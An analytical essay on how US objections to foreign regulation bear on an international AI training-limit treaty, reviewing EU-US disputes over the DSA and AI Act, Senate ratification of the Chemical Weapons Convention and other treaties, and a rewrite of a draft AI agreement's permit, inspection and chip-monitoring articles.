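Two European laws have caused most of the friction. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires large online platforms to act on reports of illegal content, assess the risks their services pose to society and open some of their data to researchers. A platform that breaks the law can be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue. The AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates uses of AI but has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and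 the developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, then test the model and report serious incidents. The Commission may examine the model, including its source code, order the developer to withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. An American company that sells a large model in Europe is therefore already subject to a foreign regulator with powers of inspection.

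At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He complained about the DSA's treatment of misinformation and the cost of complying with European privacy law. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration, though it was not binding and about sixty countries, including China, had signed it.

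President Trump added trade threats. Ten days after the speech, he told officials to consider tariffs on countries that hit American companies with digital taxes, fines or burdensome rules. In August 2025 he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports, and said that foreign digital rules gave China's largest technology companies a "complete pass". The claim was wrong about Europe, where Ireland's data regulator had fined TikTok €530 million in May for sending users' data to China. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked relief from steel tariffs to softer digital rules. The next month, the US trade representative named European companies that might face fees or restrictions in retaliation, including SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral.

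In Congress, the main complaint was censorship. The Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee published a staff report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat*, in July 2025 and a second part in February 2026. The majority argued that platforms prefer one set of content rules for the whole world, so a European law changes what Americans may post at home. According to the first report, a European Commission workshop had treated the hypothetical post "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. The Commission answered that the Digital Services Act applies only inside the EU and does not define what is illegal. Both points are fair, but the threat of fines gives platforms a reason to apply European rules in the United States voluntarily.

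In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, and the others ran groups that track hate speech and disinformation online. Breton had also helped steer the AI Act, but the department cited his work on speech. President Emmanuel Macron of France called the bans an attack on Europe's "digital sovereignty".

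The bans followed the first fine under the DSA, €120 million against Elon Musk's platform X. The Commission penalized X for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. None of these involved removing posts, yet American officials attacked the fine as censorship. Drafters of an AI agreement should expect critics to describe a disclosure rule as a restriction on speech whenever the company it covers also publishes speech.

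The AI Act met milder resistance. In April 2025 the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to a draft code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The United States has not imposed visa restrictions or tariffs over the Act's training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations, although it is the European rule most like a limit on training.

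### What Europe changed, and what companies signed

The European Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. In November 2025 it also proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to delay them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

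American pressure was probably a minor cause of Europe's retreat on AI rules. The European Commission adopted the work program that abandoned the liability law on the same day Vance spoke, too soon for his speech to have prompted it. The technical standards companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules were late. More than forty European business leaders, including those of Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, and a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had blamed regulation for part of Europe's economic weakness. The Commission denied that it was acting for Washington. It also kept the duties on the largest models and fined X during the trade dispute, which is hard to explain if the threats were working. In their August 2025 trade deal, the Europeans promised not to charge technology companies for heavy use of telecom networks, but they kept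 the Digital Services Act.

Most of the big American developers signed the code of practice that their government had opposed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, though Google warned against requirements that would expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, calling the copyright terms an overreach. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

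These signatures are weaker evidence of consent than they look, because the AI Act binds any company that sells a model in Europe and signing mainly offers an easier way to show compliance. Still, xAI accepted the safety chapter, with its risk assessments and incident reports, but rejected the chapters on disclosure and copyright, which suggests it found safety duties easier to accept.

### Global governance and rival clubs

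American officials have been more hostile to the United Nations than to Brussels. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. He also offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" with American technology. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, finds this ironic because many governments want sovereign AI to depend less on the United States. They fear that Washington could cut off chips or services during a dispute, much as American senators might fear foreign control over a chip's license.

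Washington has opposed even a UN AI body with no power to regulate. In 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI to assess evidence and publish reports. When it appointed the panel's forty members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favor and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Redesigning inspections or voting rules would not answer that objection, because it is about who convenes the work. The administration did, however, endorse a multilateral text the same month, the voluntary declaration of an AI summit in New Delhi.

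In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented "innovation sovereignty" as the US alternative. He told a meeting in Washington that the real measure of sovereignty was a country's ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Helberg was presenting a declaration on AI opportunity that asks governments not to approach AI mainly through restriction. At the same meeting, Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, dismissed "the myth of AI global governance" at the UN and at a new Chinese-led body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

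Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the Chinese-led organization in Shanghai in July. The State Department then drafted a letter telling the 35 countries that had signed the American statement that they could not keep their place while belonging to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters saw the draft but could not establish when the department meant to send it or whether officials might change it first. Qi and Yin (2026) relay the Reuters account in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, and treat the letter as coercion. The draft is hard to reconcile with the sovereignty objection, because a government that resents outside pressure on its own AI policy was preparing to restrict which organizations other governments may join.

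On September 22, 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and that the Justice Department would watch the technology instead (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Earlier that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. A new UN science report warned of a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). Trump had already called the threat of extinction a "hoax" that needed no safeguard except a "high IQ" president (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

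The day before the speech, Germany, Canada and about twenty other governments, most of them European, had called for binding safety measures and a global oversight body. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, notes that the United States did not join them, and Roytburg adds that China didn't either. The call is therefore little evidence of how Washington would treat an agreement that China had joined, but it does show how far Washington stands from its allies. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argues that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with Xi Jinping's position.

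### What Trump accepted from China

Three days after rejecting a globalist scheme, Trump's government announced an AI arrangement with Beijing that sets up the incident channel described earlier and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match almost word for word except that the American one says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026).

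Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI launch major military action by itself. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent saw no conflict between this agreement and the race for AI supremacy. The Commerce Department had tightened chip controls on China that week.

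Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding will work. It probably required little change from the United States, since Pentagon policy had called for human judgment over the use of force since 2012. The understanding has no inspectors or governing body, and neither country could easily tell whether the other was keeping its word. But it does show that Trump will make a reciprocal promise about AI to China, provided that no international organization acts as an intermediary. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

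Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027, so Republicans will lose control of the committee that published the censorship reports. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Trump will still control foreign policy, including visas, UN votes and treaty negotiations, until January 2029.

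### A convention softened for Washington

One AI treaty already contains concessions to American concerns. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires parties to ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States joined the negotiations as an observer and wanted the duties to cover only public bodies.

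The final text comes close to that. A party must apply the convention's principles to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it may apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", as long as it addresses the risks and declares which course it has chosen. It need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defense. A federal clause lets countries such as the United States fit their obligations to the division of power between the central government and the states. Parties must report to a conference of the parties, but the convention does not provide for inspectors, permits or fines.

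These terms meet nearly every sovereignty objection, but they would make a limit on AI training ineffective. Companies carry out most of the largest training runs, and a government free to choose its own "appropriate measures" for companies could accept a voluntary pledge from them and count that as compliance. The national security clause would then exempt much of the remaining training. Such freedom does less harm in a human rights treaty, because people in one country do not lose protection when another country protects its citizens badly. Under an arms control agreement, however, each country's safety depends on the others keeping to the limit.

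The United States was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's AI convention, according to Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI*, but it signed under President Biden and has not ratified. The convention had 21 signatories by June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). It needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU ratified in May 2026 but does not count toward the three because it is not a member. Canada, Japan and Israel have signed without ratifying, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

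Even this mild text could produce a dispute over votes. According to EU Monitor, the EU will try to secure 27 votes in the conference of the parties, one for each member state, while the United States would have one. The parties must adopt the voting rules by consensus within a year of the convention taking effect, so the United States could block this arrangement, but only if it joined in time. A senator might object to the 27-to-one count even though the conference could not change American obligations, since an amendment needs every party's acceptance.

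### Which complaints would follow a treaty

The table sorts the American complaints by the feature that provoked them.

| Feature | Complaint since 2025 | Would it carry over to an AI treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach across borders | European law changes what American companies do at home | Partly; Congress would make the rules for American sites, but foreigners would check them |
| Fines | Brussels takes a share of worldwide revenue | No, if only American courts punish American companies |
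| Speech | Europe censors Americans | Hardly for training limits; strongly for limits on research |
| Unequal burden | The rules fall mainly on American companies | Yes; the United States has the most chips to limit |
| Disclosure | Companies must reveal methods and data | Yes, and more strongly if China sees them |
| Foreign discretion | The Commission decides what counts as a risk | Yes, unless an American official makes the decision |

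Washington responded most harshly to fines and restrictions on speech, with tariff threats and visa bans. These are also the easiest objections for a drafter to avoid, because an agreement does not need to let a foreign body fine anyone or to regulate what chatbots say. Disclosure requirements and foreign discretion provoked less anger, but a treaty with inspections cannot avoid them completely. The strength of Washington's reaction to an issue is therefore a poor guide to how much trouble that issue would cause in a treaty.

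Washington's complaint about rules that reach across borders is the least consistent with its own conduct. As Chavez notes, the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, can compel a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data stored in any country. The chip rules that Washington tightened in November 2026 restrict data centers outside the United States. Other governments will cite both when American negotiators object to foreign rules that apply inside the United States.

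The objection that foreign rules fall mostly on American companies is harder to dismiss. Of the seven companies that the EU has classed as "gatekeepers" under its competition law for digital markets, five are American. Europeans reply that companies are classed by size and that the largest happen to be American. An equal cap on computing power would draw the same objection and the same reply.

Washington's dispute with Europe is, in one important respect, a poor guide to how it would respond to a treaty. The United States had no vote on the DSA or the AI Act and got nothing in return for the costs they imposed on its companies. Chinese companies must obey the same laws when they do business in Europe, but those laws don't limit what China trains at home, and no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories to the code of practice. A treaty would need American consent and would put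 Chinese data centers under the same limits as American ones. An official who rejects a European fine might accept a limit that also binds a rival, as the Nixon administration did in its missile agreements with the Soviet Union.

The preview is too mild in another respect. An American company that dislikes the AI Act can keep its newest model out of Europe, as Meta has done with some of its models, but it could not avoid a treaty that Congress had written into American law.

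The record also comes mostly from one administration. In March 2024 the Biden administration sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for safe and trustworthy systems and passed without a vote. A later president might return to that approach. Negotiators who want an agreement before 2029 have to deal with Trump's objection to using the UN. The obvious way is to keep the agreement outside the UN and start with only the United States and China, but that would exclude Germany, Canada and the other governments that asked for an oversight body. Those governments would have to rely on what Washington and Beijing chose to tell them, and a developer could move a forbidden training run to a country outside the agreement.

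## Whether meeting the objections has won Senate votes

A drafter who adds warrants, vetoes and expiry dates to an AI agreement assumes that senators will vote for it once the features they object to are gone. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good test of that assumption. It came close to defeat in the Senate in September 1996, and the Senate approved it seven months later with a longer list of conditions, but other things had also changed in that time.

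### A Republican treaty that stalled

The Reagan administration began negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the George H. W. Bush administration signed it in January 1993. The United States had already decided to destroy its own chemical weapons, so the treaty mainly required other countries to do the same. President Clinton sent it to the Senate that November but did little to promote it while Democrats held the majority. After the 1994 elections, Jesse Helms of North Carolina, who opposed the treaty, became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee.

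The fullest account is *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, by Krepon, Smithson and Parachini (1997). All three worked at the Stimson Center, a research group that supported the treaty. They describe how the treaty's supporters on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee outmaneuvered Helms in 1996. The committee recommended consent with seven conditions and 11 declarations (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 1996). Then Caspar Weinberger, a former defense secretary, brought senators a list of more than fifty former Reagan and Bush officials who opposed the treaty. Bob Dole, who was running for president against Clinton, warned against "illusory" arms control. The White House asked for the vote to be called off.

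Many of the opponents' arguments had little to do with sovereignty. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Spring 1996), a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the treaty would not reduce the risk of war, suit America's role in the world, allow adequate verification, punish violators or improve national security. In January 1997 Helms listed five concerns. Three were about whether the treaty would work: the weapons of Russia and other countries, verification, and the response to cheating. The other two, the primacy of the Constitution and the protection of business secrets, were sovereignty objections.

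### Sixty hours of bargaining

Hungary's ratification in October 1996 meant that the treaty would take effect on April 29, 1997, with or without the United States. Trent Lott of Mississippi, the Republican majority leader, appointed a task force of nine Republicans to negotiate with the White House. Most were hostile or skeptical, and he left out Richard Lugar of Indiana, the treaty's leading Republican supporter. The White House opened with 12 proposed conditions. By mid-March the other task force members would accept 17 conditions, but Helms would accept only eight and was demanding 21 of his own.

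Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, then negotiated with Helms directly. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997) reprints Biden's letter to other senators, in which he counted 30 hours of talks with the task force and about 28 with Helms. By April 15 they had agreed on 23 conditions. Two days later there were 28 conditions, including the rule on search warrants.

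The ban on sending samples abroad, one of the most damaging conditions, weakened inspections and may have been unnecessary. Michael Krepon writes that it came more from a "pre-emptive concession" by White House staff than from Republican insistence, but Amy Smithson, in the same collection, says that Senate staff insisted on it.

Helms and Lott also won concessions unrelated to chemical weapons. Clinton agreed to reorganize the State Department as Helms wanted, to submit changes to two other arms treaties to the Senate, and to give Helms's committee a say over paying American debts to the United Nations. Clinton denied any connection, though his national security adviser, Samuel Berger, told reporters, "If I were sitting where you were, I wouldn't believe it."

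Five more proposed conditions remained in dispute. According to the Congressional Record (1997), the Senate rejected a version containing all 33 by voice vote on April 23, then accepted the 28 together and left the other five open to motions to strike. The next day it struck out all five, by these margins in Krepon and colleagues' account:

| Condition struck out | Vote to strike |
|---|---|
| Russia must ratify first | 66–34 |
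| China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria must ratify first | 71–29 |
| The president must bar inspectors from certain countries | 56–44 |
| The treaty must lose its articles on defensive aid and chemical trade | 66–34 |
| The president must certify high confidence in verification | 56–44 |

Only the condition on inspectors dealt with foreigners entering American sites. By then the White House had met most of the sovereignty objections, and the remaining dispute was mostly about other countries' behavior.

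### Who changed their minds

The Senate consented that night, 74 to 26. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted yes, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *How Each Senator Voted on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997). Shortly before the debate, the White House had counted only eight Republicans as certain supporters, so about 21 more switched to yes or decided in the last few days.

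The conditions may have persuaded some of them. Dole changed his position on April 23 and gave the conditions as his reason, though they had not changed the treaty's text. Lott waited until the next day, when Clinton promised in writing to be prepared to withdraw if other countries used the disputed articles to spread chemical weapons. Lott then said the country was "marginally better off" with the treaty. Biden gave Lugar and John McCain of Arizona the most credit and said the treaty would have failed without them.

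Parachini (1997), in *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC*, argues that several Republicans who voted for the treaty in 1997 would have found it hard to do so in 1996, because they could not give Clinton a victory while Dole was behind in the polls. The treaty also had the support of the chemical industry and many retired commanders, and Clinton's new foreign policy team worked much harder for it. With so many influences at once, nobody can say how many votes the 28 conditions won.

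Rod Grams, a Minnesota Republican, came closest to naming terms for his vote. He told the Senate that he would vote for the treaty with all 33 conditions but would reconsider if the Senate struck any of the disputed ones. It struck five, and he voted no. Meeting his terms would have kept the United States out of the treaty until North Korea and Libya joined.

### Four other agreements

The Senate's treatment of four other agreements shows how much depends on circumstances. The table includes the 1997 vote for comparison.

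| Agreement | Result | Objection | Concession | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Approved, 74–26 | Foreigners would search private plants | 28 conditions; unrelated favors | Democratic president, Republican Senate; military and industry support; a deadline |
| Nuclear test ban, 1999 | Rejected, 48–51 | A permanent ban would tie American hands while others cheated | Safeguards, including readiness to withdraw if the arsenal needed testing | Democratic president, Republican Senate; serving military chiefs in favor, former defense secretaries against; little industry involvement |
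| IAEA Additional Protocol, 2004 | Approved without a roll call | Inspectors might reach secret sites | National security exclusion | Republican president and Senate; Pentagon support; few inspections expected |
| New START, 2010 | Approved, 71–26 | The treaty might restrict American missile defenses | Written assurances; about $85 billion for nuclear weapons work over ten years | Democratic president and Senate; military support; weapons laboratories gained funding |
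| Disability convention, 2012 | Rejected, 61–38 | A UN committee would interfere with parents and home schooling | No direct effect in court; limits protecting the states | Democratic president and Senate; support from business and veterans' groups; session after an election |

The disability convention is the clearest case against relying on better drafting. Under it, other countries would adopt protections much like those in the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. The proposed conditions stated that it would not be self-executing or disturb the division of power between Washington and the states, and that American law already met its requirements. Dole, who had been disabled since the Second World War, came to the Senate floor in a wheelchair to support it. Opponents still warned that officials could use it to override parents' decisions about their children, and the convention fell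 five votes short.

Even so, timing may have contributed to that defeat. In September 2012, 36 Republican senators signed a letter opposing action on any treaty in the session after the November election. That was enough senators to block the convention, regardless of its conditions. The Senate had approved New START in a post-election session two years earlier.

New START limits American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons and provides for inspections in both countries. The Obama administration spent months negotiating with Jon Kyl of Arizona, then the second-ranking Senate Republican, over money to modernize the nuclear arsenal, and promised most of what he had asked for. Kyl still voted against the treaty, but 13 Republicans voted for it. A concession can therefore help win votes even if it fails to win over the senator who demanded it, because other senators can tell their voters that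 they got something in return.

The test ban had a much worse start. Republicans refused for two years to hold hearings on it, then scheduled a vote at less than two weeks' notice. Facing defeat, Clinton asked for a delay. Sixty-two senators from both parties supported one, but a few Republicans blocked it. The directors of the weapons laboratories were also uncertain whether they could maintain the arsenal indefinitely without tests, and no ratification condition could have settled that.

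In the four roll calls, almost all Democrats and their independent allies voted yes, so the outcome depended on how many seats they held and how many Republicans joined them.

| Treaty | Republican votes needed | Republican votes won |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 22 | 29 |
| Test ban | About 22 | 4 |
| New START | 7 | 13 |
| Disability | 13 | 8 |

New START began with 58 votes from Democrats and their allies, and the disability convention with 53. If the disability convention had also started with 58, the same eight Republican votes would have brought it to 66, exactly the number it needed to pass.

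All four of those treaties came from Democratic presidents. The INF Treaty, which brought Soviet inspectors to Utah, passed 93 to 5 in 1988 under Reagan and a Democratic Senate majority. A Republican president can reassure senators who would distrust the same text from a Democrat. Democrats won the Senate in the November 2026 elections, so there will again be a Republican president and a Democratic Senate in January 2027, but that will help an AI agreement only if Trump wants one.

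Five cases are too few to separate the effects of drafting, timing, party control, presidential effort, military advice and industry support. The sample also leaves out agreements that never reached a vote, such as the Law of the Sea, which stalled despite changes made to satisfy Washington. The cases show that concessions are not always enough, but not that the chemical weapons treaty would have passed without them.

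### Are the objections sincere?

On one reading, sovereignty objections are constitutional concerns that careful drafting can meet. Kyl set out those concerns in *The War of Law*, a 2013 Foreign Affairs article written with Douglas Feith, a former Pentagon official, and John Fonte of the Hudson Institute. They argued that lawyers and judges were importing international norms into American law without the consent of elected officials. They objected less to treaties the Senate had approved than to rules that developed afterwards or that the Senate had never accepted. A fixed training limit backed by an act of Congress would largely meet this objection, but giving a Director-General the power to change the limit would not.

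Kyl had defended his side in similar terms in 1997, telling the Senate that opposition to the chemical weapons treaty was "not based on politics". He asked for the record to show that he had voted for the version with 33 conditions. He gave up little by doing so, because those conditions would have kept the United States out of the treaty for years. He later voted against all four treaties in the roll calls above. His record is consistent with demanding principles, but also with opposition to any realistic draft.

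The other reading is that sovereignty is often a justification for opposition that has other causes. Andrew Moravcsik, a political scientist at Princeton, made a version of this argument in *The Paradox of U.S. Human Rights Policy* (2005). He explained American reluctance to join human rights treaties by the country's power, its stable democracy, the strength of its conservative minority and a political system that gives minorities many ways to block action. In his view, conservatives resisted these treaties largely because the treaties favored liberal policies at home. Frank Holman's fear in the 1950s that a covenant would bring racial equality fits this explanation well. Arms control fits it less well, since limiting missiles favors neither liberal nor conservative policy on schools or civil rights.

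Some opposition was openly partisan in 1997 too. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Defeat the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997) called the vote a test of whether Republicans would resist the "internationalist ploys of Bill Clinton and Madeleine Albright", his secretary of state. In 1996 Senator Claiborne Pell, a Democrat, had said that some of the criticism seemed to come from "a simple desire to kill the treaty", according to the Congressional Record's *Deferral of Action on Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996). Neither remark establishes what most opponents believed, and some may have sincerely held their objections while also welcoming a defeat for Clinton.

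The most useful evidence for telling the two readings apart would be the vote of a senator who had named acceptable terms in advance and received them. A yes vote would suggest that the objection was sincere, while a no vote would count against its sincerity unless the senator had also raised other objections from the start. Helms won most of his conditions and still voted no, but he is a poor test because he had always doubted that the treaty would work.

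Another test is whether senators applied the sovereignty objection consistently. In 1993, 34 of the 44 Republican senators voted for the North American Free Trade Agreement, which let panels including Canadians and Mexicans replace American courts in reviewing certain import duties. This transferred more legal authority than a chemical inspection does. Senators who accepted those panels but rejected inspectors on principle owed an explanation, though some could reasonably have answered that the economic gains were worth it.

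Some senators' votes varied by treaty. Lugar supported the chemical weapons treaty, New START and the disability convention but opposed the test ban. McCain supported the chemical weapons treaty and the disability convention but opposed New START and the test ban. Neither simply followed a party line, so an AI agreement's terms would matter to senators like them. But both gave weight to whether a treaty would work, so a concession that weakens inspections could lose such senators' votes.

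### What voters say

Public support did not protect the chemical weapons treaty. In February 1997 the Mellman Group and Wirthlin Worldwide, two polling firms, found that 84 percent of 1,000 adults favored it and 13 percent opposed it. After the Luntz firm polled 900 Americans in April, the Center for Security Policy, which led the campaign against the treaty, announced "overwhelming public opposition to a flawed" convention. Few people knew the treaty well, so a pollster's description could easily determine their answers.

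Experiments give better evidence about design, because researchers can change one feature of a hypothetical agreement at a time. In a 2013 study, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to choose between climate agreements. Support rose when an agreement cost households less and included more countries. That suggests Americans would be more willing to accept limits on AI if China accepted them too. But climate agreements rarely involve a military rival's inspectors, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters would accept Chinese officials in a Virginia data center.

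The president's reputation matters as well. Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argued in 2018 that presidents seen as soft on defense must offer senators more to win ratification, because voters look to hawkish politicians for reassurance. Obama's spending on nuclear weapons fits that argument. The most valuable concession such a president can make may be unrelated to sovereignty.

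Polls on AI show broad support for caution. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 adults about superhuman AI. Sixty-four percent said nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Five percent wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

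Neither question mentioned a treaty, China or foreign inspectors. A pollster could describe the same training limit to several groups, telling one that only American officials would inspect, another that Chinese observers would accompany them, and a third that an international body could change the limit. Comparing the groups' answers would show which features reduce support. The pollster should also ask whether people would vote against a senator over the issue, since Lott could delay the chemical weapons treaty for months even though five out of six Americans said they wanted it.

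## One draft agreement rewritten to meet the objections

A skeptical Senate would almost certainly reject the MIRI draft as it stands. The table below rewrites the articles most likely to lose it votes, using the substitutes that weaken each objection while reducing assurance the least.

The rewrite also raises the threshold for banned training runs from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, the permit threshold from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, and the cluster size that owners must register from 16 to 1,000 H100-equivalents. The higher ban threshold leaves room for a useful military exemption, which the draft's does not. The changes also free nearly all universities and small firms from the rules. A cluster just under the new registration size could reach the permit threshold in about a month but would be far too slow to reach the ban threshold.

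The drawback is a looser limit. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is about 25 times the size of DeepSeek-R1's. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

| Article | Present text | Objection | Substitute | Assurance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| III: Council and emergency powers | The Director-General can change limits for 30 days; the council can amend the agreement | Foreigners make rules for Americans | The Director-General recommends and national regulators decide; the Senate votes on amendments | An emergency limit may start late, or in one country only |
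| IV: Training permits | American and Chinese inspectors must both sign | A Chinese official could forbid a run in Virginia | An American official decides; a Chinese objection delays the run ten days | China cannot stop a run it considers unlawful |
| V: Declared chip sites | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents go into monitored sites; the technical body approves chip transfers | Owners lose control of their property | Register clusters above 1,000; report transfers without asking permission | Small clusters escape notice |
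| VII: Chip-use checks | Continuous monitoring; the council may get a remote off switch | Foreigners could disable American chips | Devices that only observe; American officials order shutdowns; a capped military exemption | A government can delay a shutdown; work at exempt sites stays hidden |
| VIII and IX: Research | No funding, teaching or publishing of prohibited work; foreign interviewers and auditors | Citizens lose free speech | Permits for large experiments; limits on public funding; American officials ask agreed questions | Published methods keep improving |
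| X: Challenge inspections | Both council members must approve; access within 24 hours; all findings go to both governments | Foreigners search private property and learn trade secrets | No veto; American officers search with a warrant while foreign observers choose what to examine; only conclusions leave the site | Some searches fail for lack of evidence |
| XII: Protective actions | Any party may sabotage or bomb a suspected project as a last resort | A treaty would license attacks on the United States | Delete the article; fix trade penalties in advance | A weaker deterrent |

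### The hard choices

The new Article III could provide that a change proposed by the Director-General takes effect in a country only when that country's regulator adopts it. Negotiators would then have to decide whether an American emergency limit should wait for a Chinese one. A compromise would let either regulator impose a limit immediately, but the limit would lapse after 90 days unless the other country had matched it. The draft also lets the council set the budget and bill its members, so the rewrite should make American payments depend on approval by Congress.

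Article IV's list of approved training techniques helps expose forbidden research, because any other technique in a monitored run would be evidence of it. Without the research ban, the list loses most of its purpose. American officials could record the techniques a company uses without having to approve them. That would remove a burden on inventors, but a more efficient method could enter use before anyone had considered whether to lower the training ceiling.

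For Article V, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth and those above 100 by the hundredth, with the smallest taking two years. The rewrite keeps only the first two steps. It would still cover most chips, since relatively few sites hold the vast majority. But Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and a threshold that exempts an American university would also exempt a small warehouse of smuggled chips.

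The military exemption in Article VII needs its own limit. If each government could exempt 2,000 H100s, those chips would need about four years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. If regulators later lowered the ceiling to 10^25 to keep up with better algorithms, the same chips could complete a forbidden run in about five months. The exempt stock therefore has to shrink with the ceiling, or the military has to accept automated checks inside its buildings, and the Pentagon would dislike both options.

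Research limits are the hardest part to replace. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the size of cluster worth monitoring shrinks at the same rate, from 1,000 H100-equivalents to 16 in about three years and nine months, and to a single H100 in a little over six years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language guide to the draft, gives an H100 three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Ordinary computers would therefore follow one or two years later. A cap on training would probably slow this trend, because researchers test new methods on large clusters. Even with that slowdown, the rewritten agreement could gain years, but probably not the decades that the draft is meant to provide.

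Stricter monitoring of researchers would also carry risks. In the version of *Article IX* on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, an international agency, rather than the United States and China, supplies the auditors inside AI organizations. This would ease the fear of Chinese spies but not the fear of foreign supervision. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that others could misuse the verification methods. The draft would also track where some researchers work, and a government could use that record to pressure its critics among them.

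Article X would discourage whistleblowers, its best source of evidence. It protects their identities in one rule, but another rule requires unfiltered sharing with Washington and Beijing and makes no exception for them. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret data center could not know which rule would prevail. The article also protects people who take their evidence straight to another government, and voids any confidentiality agreement that would prevent this. An American engineer could take a company's secrets to Beijing and claim the treaty's protection. The rewrite should protect only reports to the technical body or the person's own government, and let the body withhold names from everyone. Some Chinese engineers would still distrust a body that China helps to run.

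To accept the rewritten Article X, senators would also have to give up the United States' veto over inspections at home and rely on warrants and the yearly cap instead.

Deleting Article XII would weaken the agreement less than it seems. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement could leave the threat of force unstated, as similar agreements often do. They included it to strengthen deterrence and to limit the use of force. The article requires an attacker to explain its purpose publicly, stop once the danger has passed and not annex territory. Deleting it would remove these limits along with the permission to attack. But senators would no longer have to vote for a text that permits a foreign air strike on Virginia, and governments would keep whatever right of self-defense they have under the UN Charter.

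### How concessions combine

To win votes, negotiators could go further and copy the nuclear protocol's unlimited security exclusion, let the accused country veto an inspection, and let each government report on itself. Each concession has a precedent and might be tolerable alone.

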